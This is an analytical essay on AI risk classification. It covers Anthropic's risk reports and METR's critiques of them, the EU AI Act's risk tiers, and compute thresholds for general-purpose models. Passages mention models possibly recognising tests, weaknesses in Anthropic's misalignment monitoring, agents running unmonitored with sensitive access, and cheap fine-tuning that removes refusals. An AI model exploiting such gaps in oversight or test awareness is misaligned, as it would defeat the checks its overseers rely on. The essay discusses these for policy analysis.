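Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

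These reports can reveal problems that a level would leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a case from the August report in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. The reports still have gaps. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, identifies three threats in the August report: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are again not a separate category.

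In October 2026 METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, reviewed the report's argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and that its methods might not have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

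The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

A level alone could not have produced this useful disagreement, because two people can accept the label "low risk" for opposite reasons, one because the model is weak and the other because its safeguards are strong. If METR is right, the case for low risk will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place. The policy allows early arguments to rely heavily on a model's limitations, with more evidence expected later. But it doesn't say exactly how good an argument must be, or what happens if outside experts reject it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is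 adequate.

METR's reviews of the argument about automated research show the same pattern. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February report, judges that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The argument about risk was better supported than the judgement about the threshold, which supports Anthropic's decision to rely less on levels.

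An argument is harder for the public to check, though. The August report is 186 pages long, and the policy doesn't guarantee an outside review of every report. It requires one if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. It also requires one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, requests it, but that review may be private. METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

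## The risk tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, from banned to unregulated. These tiers are law, unlike Anthropic's safety levels, which the company could rewrite or drop. Authorities can penalise a company that avoids the rules by putting its system in too low a tier. A system's tier depends mainly on its purpose, so products built on the same model can be in different tiers.

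### The pyramid and the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, draws the tiers as a pyramid. Its main web page on the law, *AI Act*, describes "4 levels of risk".

| Tier | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Nine practices, such as social scoring | None, because the Act bans them |
| High risk | Some safety components, and certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit | Risk management, good data, testing, human oversight and a formal check against the rules |
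| Limited risk | Systems that talk to people or generate content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark the content |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | None, though the Act encourages voluntary codes |

The Act itself has one article on banned practices, one on high-risk systems and one on transparency, but the terms "limited risk" and "minimal risk" come mostly from the Commission. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing software that works with the Act, notes that the law doesn't clearly define either of them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists only three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal.

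The Act's classes can overlap, unlike the layers of a pyramid. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and it must also tell the applicants that it is a machine. The transparency duties are better understood as rules that can apply on top of the high-risk ones.

The tiers also don't account for how many people a system affects. A program that ranks job applicants is in the same tier whether one bakery or a thousand large employers use it. Capability matters mainly for general-purpose models, which have separate rules in the Act.

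### How a system becomes high-risk

A company that wants to sell an AI system in the EU has to classify it first. If the Act doesn't ban what the system does, the company checks Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be high-risk.

The product route covers AI in goods that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices. The AI system must be one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product. AI in a surgical robot can qualify. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) counts 20 of them, so a company may need to know a good deal of law besides the AI Act.

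The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Other uses in those areas don't count. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, while a chatbot that explains company policies to new employees generally isn't.

The Annex III route depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that develops or markets the system) describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. SAE's driving levels also depend on the maker's intention, but the EU's rule is easier to check because an outsider can read a company's advertisements.

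The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the Commission's reading, adding a human reviewer can't take a system out of the high-risk tier, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the tier. On the autonomy ladders, by contrast, an agent usually has a lower level if a person must approve its actions.

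A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

| Condition | Can be exempt | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
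| Detects unusual patterns in past decisions | Shows where an official's past decisions departed from the usual pattern | Suggests outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions an official needs | Recommends how to decide the case |

A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work.

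The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can overrule its decision. The test consists only of the four conditions and doesn't include a separate estimate of how much harm the system could do. A system that meets one condition can therefore leave the high-risk tier even if some risk remains.

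### Three systems classified

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the top five. This is a high-risk use under the employment heading of Annex III. The scores influence who gets an interview, even if recruiters can overrule them. The exemption doesn't apply, because scoring applicants is more than a preparatory task and predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling.

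Small changes to a product can change whether it counts as high-risk. Software that only converts CVs to a common file format could be exempt. Software that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the employment heading, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

A general chatbot is harder to classify because its maker may never have mentioned hiring. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them.

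If the provider clearly excludes hiring and an employer sets up the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the system's purpose and can take on the legal duties of a provider. This seems sensible, but it could surprise a small business that thinks of itself as a customer.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that this may be a demanding standard. Many providers name recruitment or human resources in their marketing. According to *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* by abeldantas, a member of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, large model providers argue that the paragraph would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because such a model can do almost anything. abeldantas replies that providers can avoid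 this by genuinely limiting high-risk uses, as they already do when they train models to refuse to give weapons instructions.

The reply is right about the text, which concerns how a provider presents and limits its system as well as what the system can do. But the task is harder than the comparison with weapons suggests, because a request to summarise ten CVs looks much like any other office work. A filter that blocked hiring decisions would probably block many harmless requests too, so providers would have to rely more on clear documents and contracts than on refusals.

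The third system is a companion chatbot that a distressed teenager talks to every night. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers friendship or emotional support. The chatbot may well infer that the teenager is unhappy, but Annex III covers emotion recognition only when it relies on biometric data, and the Commission's draft doesn't count typed words as biometric data. If the chatbot uses only text and its maker doesn't sell it as a medical device, the maker's main duty under the tiers is to ensure that the teenager is told it is a machine.

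If the maker adds a feature that infers sadness from the teenager's voice, the chatbot could become high-risk, because a voice can be biometric data. It could be illegal if it manipulated the teenager or exploited their vulnerability in a harmful way, since the Act bans both. But a text chatbot that does neither, and gives a suicidal teenager bad advice, is likely to remain in the "limited risk" tier. This is lower than the tier for the CV software, even though the chatbot might contribute to a death and the CV software can keep someone from getting a job.

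### How hard classification is in practice

The first sizeable study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), dates from March 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the Act. It classified AI systems that companies used for their own work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the number of systems as 106. The study found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. If every unclear system were high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

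The 40% is how often people who had studied the draft texts could not settle on an answer, not an error rate. The drafts have since changed, and the 2023 classifications do not reflect the exemption in Article 6(3), so the study is now mostly useful as history.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applies the final law to public descriptions of 2,451 AI uses at 628 German startups. A language model helped classify them, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 of the startups (11%) because the descriptions lacked detail or the risk tier depended on where customers would use the product. For example, software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine.

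Of the other 559 startups, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a banned product. The institute compares the high-risk share with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate doesn't hold for German startups.

The two figures measure different things, however, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that would be high-risk, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its uses was. The startups had about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the chance that a startup had at least one high-risk use would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. Uses within one company are probably similar, so the true share of high-risk uses is likely to be above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's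 range. The researchers also didn't apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which would have moved some startups to a lower tier.

Neither study shows how well ordinary employees classify their own systems. Schnitzer and his colleagues, who all work at Siemens, tested this with 78 people at a company with over 100,000 employees. They built an online tool that turned the Act into a series of questions, with definitions and examples. Eleven people used it while researchers watched, and only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

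The other 67 used the tool on their own, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the product route, which asks whether another EU law requires an outside assessment. In the observed sessions, several people also misread the question about banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong class as a result. The study mainly measured difficulty, so we can't tell from it what share of the final answers were wrong. People without the tool would presumably have struggled more.

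Automated tools also misclassify systems. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, a classifier sorted artificial descriptions of AI systems by risk tier. It found 88% of the high-risk systems, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were labelled correctly. It had trouble separating "limited" from "minimal" risk, which is understandable given how little the Act says about them. Real products with vague marketing are likely to be harder to classify than descriptions written for a test.

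The Commission's draft guidelines should help, since they contain dozens of worked examples, but they came late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were due by February 2, 2026 and were open for comment until June 23. The part on Annex III alone runs to about 147 pages, which suggests that the term "high-risk" needs a lot of explanation.

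### Nudification and the ban of December 2026

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The original Act banned eight practices, and making fake nudes was not one of them. Such an app would not have counted as high-risk either, because it isn't a safety component of a regulated product and none of the uses in Annex III covers it. The transparency rules would have applied because the app generates synthetic images. This would have put it in the same tier as a shop's customer service chatbot, with a duty to mark its pictures as artificial.

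A mark of this kind addresses the wrong harm, because it may stop viewers from believing that a picture is real, but the person in it has still lost control of their image. Other laws, such as data protection rules, also apply to these apps. But someone who relied on the pyramid would have considered nudification a minor problem. In January 2026 there was an international outcry because people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to digitally undress women and children in photographs.

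The EU then changed the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the law as a way to simplify the rules, but the law also added a ninth banned practice. The ban covers AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since December 2, 2026.

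On December 1, a nudification app was probably a "limited risk" system under the Act, and on December 2 it was illegal. The app was equally dangerous on both days, but a tier reflects what lawmakers have decided about a use, and they may decide late. The change skipped the high-risk tier completely, which suggests that the original placement was far too low.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

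The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems on the Annex III list will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

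The transparency rules, by contrast, mostly took effect in August 2026. The companion chatbot now has to tell the teenager that it is a machine, but the CV software doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Until at least the end of 2027, calling an AI product "high-risk" doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. Some older products may go unchecked for longer, because the Act exempts many systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly.

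There was a practical case for the delay, since companies can't easily meet requirements that nobody has spelled out. But it postpones the requirements for the tier that covers decisions about jobs, loans and public benefits, where the people affected often can't tell that AI was involved.

### The incentive to avoid the high-risk tier

The cost of compliance gives companies a reason to stay out of the high-risk tier. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. The institute also advises startups to consider the tier early in product planning. This could lead a company to build a safer hiring tool, or to change how it describes the same tool to keep it out of the tier.

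The Commission evidently expects some companies to try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system, such as a CV scorer, into parts that look harmless. Its draft prevents this by treating linked programs as one system if they jointly influence a decision about a person. The same rule applies to groups of AI agents that work together.

There is little direct evidence so far that companies have changed or relabelled their products for this reason. The dispute over paragraph 12 shows that large providers want to keep general-purpose systems out of the tier, but it does not show that they are evading the rule. Better evidence may come once the duties begin, because providers that use the exemption will have to register, and researchers could then compare the registered descriptions with the companies' advertisements.

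### Do the tiers rest on evidence?

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the Act is less risk-based than it appears. The Act gives the Commission criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but no official document explains how lawmakers applied such criteria to choose the original list. The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and the member states then added more banned and high-risk uses with little explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

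Ebers also thinks that fixed lists can cover harmless tools, such as a program that finds duplicate records, because someone uses them in a listed area. The lists can also miss risky tools, such as robots that keep elderly people company but don't count as medical devices. The companion chatbot is left out in a similar way. Ebers also objects that the Act, unlike EU law on medical devices, considers a system's risks without weighing its benefits.

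CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned Ebers's study, as it discloses in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Its members could gain from lighter rules, and it used the study to warn other countries against copying the Act without careful thought. Ebers acknowledges the association's support and describes the research as independent. The funding is a weak reason to dismiss the argument about missing evidence, which is easy to check against the Commission's own documents, but a better reason for caution about the claim that the Act regulates too much. The duplicate finder, for instance, can use the exemption, and its provider then has only the fairly small burden of writing a short assessment and registering the system.

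The best reply to Ebers is that lists give legal certainty. A company can look up whether hiring software is high-risk, and the answer should be the same in every member state. If each company had to estimate the probability and severity of harm from its own product, the estimates would be unreliable and would probably favour the company. Lawmakers also can't always wait for good data on harm, which is hard to collect when, for example, rejected job applicants rarely learn that software was responsible.

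The studies of classification weaken this reply, since many companies can't tell which risk tier their systems fall into even with a list. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) goes further, arguing that the Act's fixed definitions create a false sense of certainty about a technology that is still changing. The paper is mainly about general-purpose models, but nudification supports its broader point.

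The Commission has to review Annex III every year, and it can add or remove uses without a new law. Ebers says the Act contains the tools to fix many of its faults. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of hiring software fairly quickly, while adding companion chatbots would probably require Parliament and the member states to amend the Act again.

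## Training-compute thresholds in law

Training-compute thresholds classify general-purpose AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's risk tiers depend on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recount in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that ChatGPT and similar products appeared while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Lawmakers responded by adding separate rules for the underlying models and used training compute to decide which fall into the strictest class. The EU set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while American lawmakers have preferred 10²⁶, ten times as much.

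### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers would ideally sort models by what they can do, but that is hard to know in advance. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market, and it calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for those abilities.

A developer can estimate a training run's compute much earlier, because it has to reserve the chips before training starts. Suppose it has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Running at half that speed, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about 234.

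Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with both capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it. They considered it the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny.

Compute also accounts for both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, whereas size alone can be misleading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give figures for eight fairly small models. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute to train (7.5 × 10²² FLOP), while a model with one billion parameters took nearly nine times as much.

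### The lines and what they trigger

| Rule | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Also testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government |
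| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, plus a revenue test for the main duties | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Large developers publish safety protocols |

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

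The 10²⁵ threshold is firmer. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The "systemic risk" label therefore describes a model before safeguards, as OpenAI's High and Critical ratings do.

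Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

Lawyers disagree about what the "systemic risk" label means. The European Commission reads it as covering any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such a model must also pose a systemic risk as the EU AI Act separately defines it. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the concept is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models, and that it leaves private companies to decide much of what it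 means.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law still uses 10²⁶ operations to define a "frontier" model. But it identifies the large developers with the most duties by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million.

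A company's revenue shows whether it can afford the paperwork and is a rough sign of how many people use its products, but it doesn't measure what its models can do. A well-funded start-up could train a model that is excellent at breaking into computers and avoid the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

### Working out a model's compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

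C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
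| Large | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Using the total in the formula would give a training compute of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU threshold, but the real figure is a third of the threshold. The Commission recommends the formula only for certain "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

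Developers can also multiply the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. Either way, the Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the 10²⁵ threshold without knowing it. This margin doesn't matter for most models, which are far from the threshold.

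Outsiders have a much harder time measuring training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes reached 10²⁵, but rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it often estimates compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ to train, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler are probably right that outsiders can verify compute, but only with access to the company's records.

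### Which compute the EU counts

Developers generally have to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines settle some less obvious cases.

| Counts | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including data that the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
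| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model for distillation |
| Any other computing that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models |

The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the parent. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier table generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so this takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 7 × 10²³. The small model's official total is 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of the EU threshold. Counting the parent's training as well would bring the total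 to 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold.

Excluding the parent model's compute is defensible, because a small model rarely learns everything its parent can do, and counting the parent's compute would put many modest models in the top class. But if a small model did learn one dangerous ability, its compute figure would not reflect it.

A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model in the table, that would be over 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute, so the one-third rule, which is only indicative, is a poor guide to changes that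 remove safeguards and add little knowledge.

### Why the proxy is weakening

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed halved each year (a rate invented for illustration), a model with the same ability, including the same ability to help a criminal, would need only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, well below the EU line.

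Epoch's test of its own method gives some idea of how much efficiency varies. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Some of this is noise, because a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters scored like a model trained with only about two-thirds of its compute.

A model can do better on a hard question by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, but this run-time computing doesn't add to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging rules attach no duty to run-time computing. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures, that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one model might need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute at run time. Real models show signs of this effect. Epoch won't estimate compute from the test scores of reasoning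 models such as OpenAI's o1, because the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold for them. The software around a model also affects its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

Specialised training can also produce powerful models with little compute. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. The 2023 US order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 would have crossed that threshold, but the EU has no equivalent.

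Meyers and colleagues conclude that compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk, and want the EU's AI Office to reconsider compute's role. Amazon and Microsoft, which could gain from a change, supported or contributed to the project, though the three researchers take sole responsibility for their views. Ansari goes further and believes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

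Compute is not the only thing that affects a model's capabilities, but the two are related closely enough that Epoch could estimate compute from test scores to within a factor of about two. Models differ in compute by factors of thousands, so a compute threshold can still separate a leading company's main model from a student's project. It is much less reliable for distinguishing two models on either side of the threshold when one used twice as much compute as the other.

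### A number from 2023

Epoch's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP runs to about mid-2025, and Epoch names another 22 that might belong on it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure Epoch calls speculative.

Both counts are higher now. In a separate projection based on past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold, which only one or two models had crossed by mid-2025, would then cover more models than some regulators could examine closely.

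France and Germany were already pushing for a higher EU threshold in July 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who worries much more about AI's dangers than about regulatory burden, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission's *Article 51*, including amendments up to July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

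The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when algorithms or hardware improve enough. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more models will exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models below it will become more capable.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A model that crossed 10²⁵ in 2023 may be far behind the frontier today, which on this view supports France and Germany's position. If the aim is to find models that could help someone build a weapon, however, later progress in other models hardly matters, because a model that could do this in 2024 can still do it in 2026. Raising the threshold would then exempt dangerous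 models from scrutiny just because they had become ordinary.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the threshold with expert advice. Regular reviews would be better than leaving a 2023 number in place by default, but someone still has to choose between the two aims.

### Models below the line

The Commission can place a general-purpose model in the top class even if its compute is below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Only one of the criteria concerns compute, and the others include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The developer must comply from the day it learns of the decision and wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

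This power makes the EU's scheme much more sensible than a compute threshold alone. It covers exposure and access to tools, which most capability ladders leave out. It could also deal with a distilled model or one that reasons at length, if the Commission identifies the model.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use the power on the protein model, because a model has to meet only one of the Act's conditions. It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which it must be for the power to apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that doesn't generate language, images or video normally isn't general-purpose, and a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks isn't either. Specializing in one kind of biology could therefore both make a model dangerous and put it outside these rules.

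Developers of models below the threshold also have less reason to report problems. Meyers and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models without the "systemic risk" label have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or report serious incidents. The Commission may therefore lack the evidence it needs to designate such a model.

### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, not to measure how dangerous they are. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy".

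Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. Fifty models exceed a compute threshold, including 16 of the dangerous ones. Testing those 50 takes far less work than testing all 1,000, and it covers most of the dangerous models. Few other measures could identify such a group before any model has been tested.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models without regulators noticing. Suppose officials test the 50 models above the line and find that 16 are dangerous, while four more dangerous models are among the 950 below it that nobody has to examine. If better algorithms moved six more dangerous models below the line, and six harmless ones took their place above it, officials would still test 50 models but find only ten dangerous ones. They might well conclude that AI was becoming safer. A regulator can find out about false alarms from its own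 tests, but it would have to test some models below the line to learn how many dangerous ones it was missing. A small random sample would be enough to start with.

The defence also depends on the closer look taking place. In the EU it should, since most of the extra duties consist of testing models and managing what the tests find. The defence is weaker for people who read "systemic risk" as a finding that a model is dangerous. The Act presumes that a model has advanced abilities at 10²⁵ operations, without requiring anyone to show that it can do anything harmful.

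Researchers have proposed other filters to the Commission. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several general tests, such as science questions and programming, into one measure of capability and comparing it with a reference model. This measure would reflect improvements in algorithms, which training compute doesn't. But the score wouldn't be available until after training, and an average of general tests could hide one dangerous skill, as an AGI level can. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some harms, such as those from bias, become serious only when use is widespread. Using compute, capability and reach together would miss fewer models than using any one of them, but it would mean more work for everybody.

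### The American approach of 2026

The US federal government no longer has a compute threshold like the one in the 2023 order. Under the voluntary testing arrangement that followed an executive order in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency used classified benchmarks, not compute, to choose which models to cover.

Benchmarks test what a model can do, so they may well identify dangerous models better than compute does. There is also a decent reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to look harmless on a public test, and criminals could use it to train dangerous ones. But with a secret test, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat similar models alike. A developer can check whether its model meets the EU's compute threshold using only a formula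 and its own records.

The government went further that month, imposing national security restrictions that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline temporarily. The models' skill at finding software flaws was probably part of the reason. Epoch's trend suggests that around 30 models were approaching or past 10²⁶ by then, so training compute alone could hardly have singled out these two.

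"National security" explains why the government acted but gives other companies no threshold to compare their models with. Officials could publish one and still keep their test questions secret. OpenAI's framework, for example, publicly states what a model must be able to do to count as Critical in cybersecurity.

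## Experiments on how labels and categories change judgements of risk

Defenders of compute thresholds treat a label such as "systemic risk" as a reason to examine a model, not as a finding that it is dangerous. Experiments can test whether other people treat labels the same way. The best-controlled ones give all participants the same facts and randomly vary only the label. Researchers have varied the names of AI systems and the warnings on chatbots in this way, but apparently never a full AI capability ladder.

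### Calling a system "AI"

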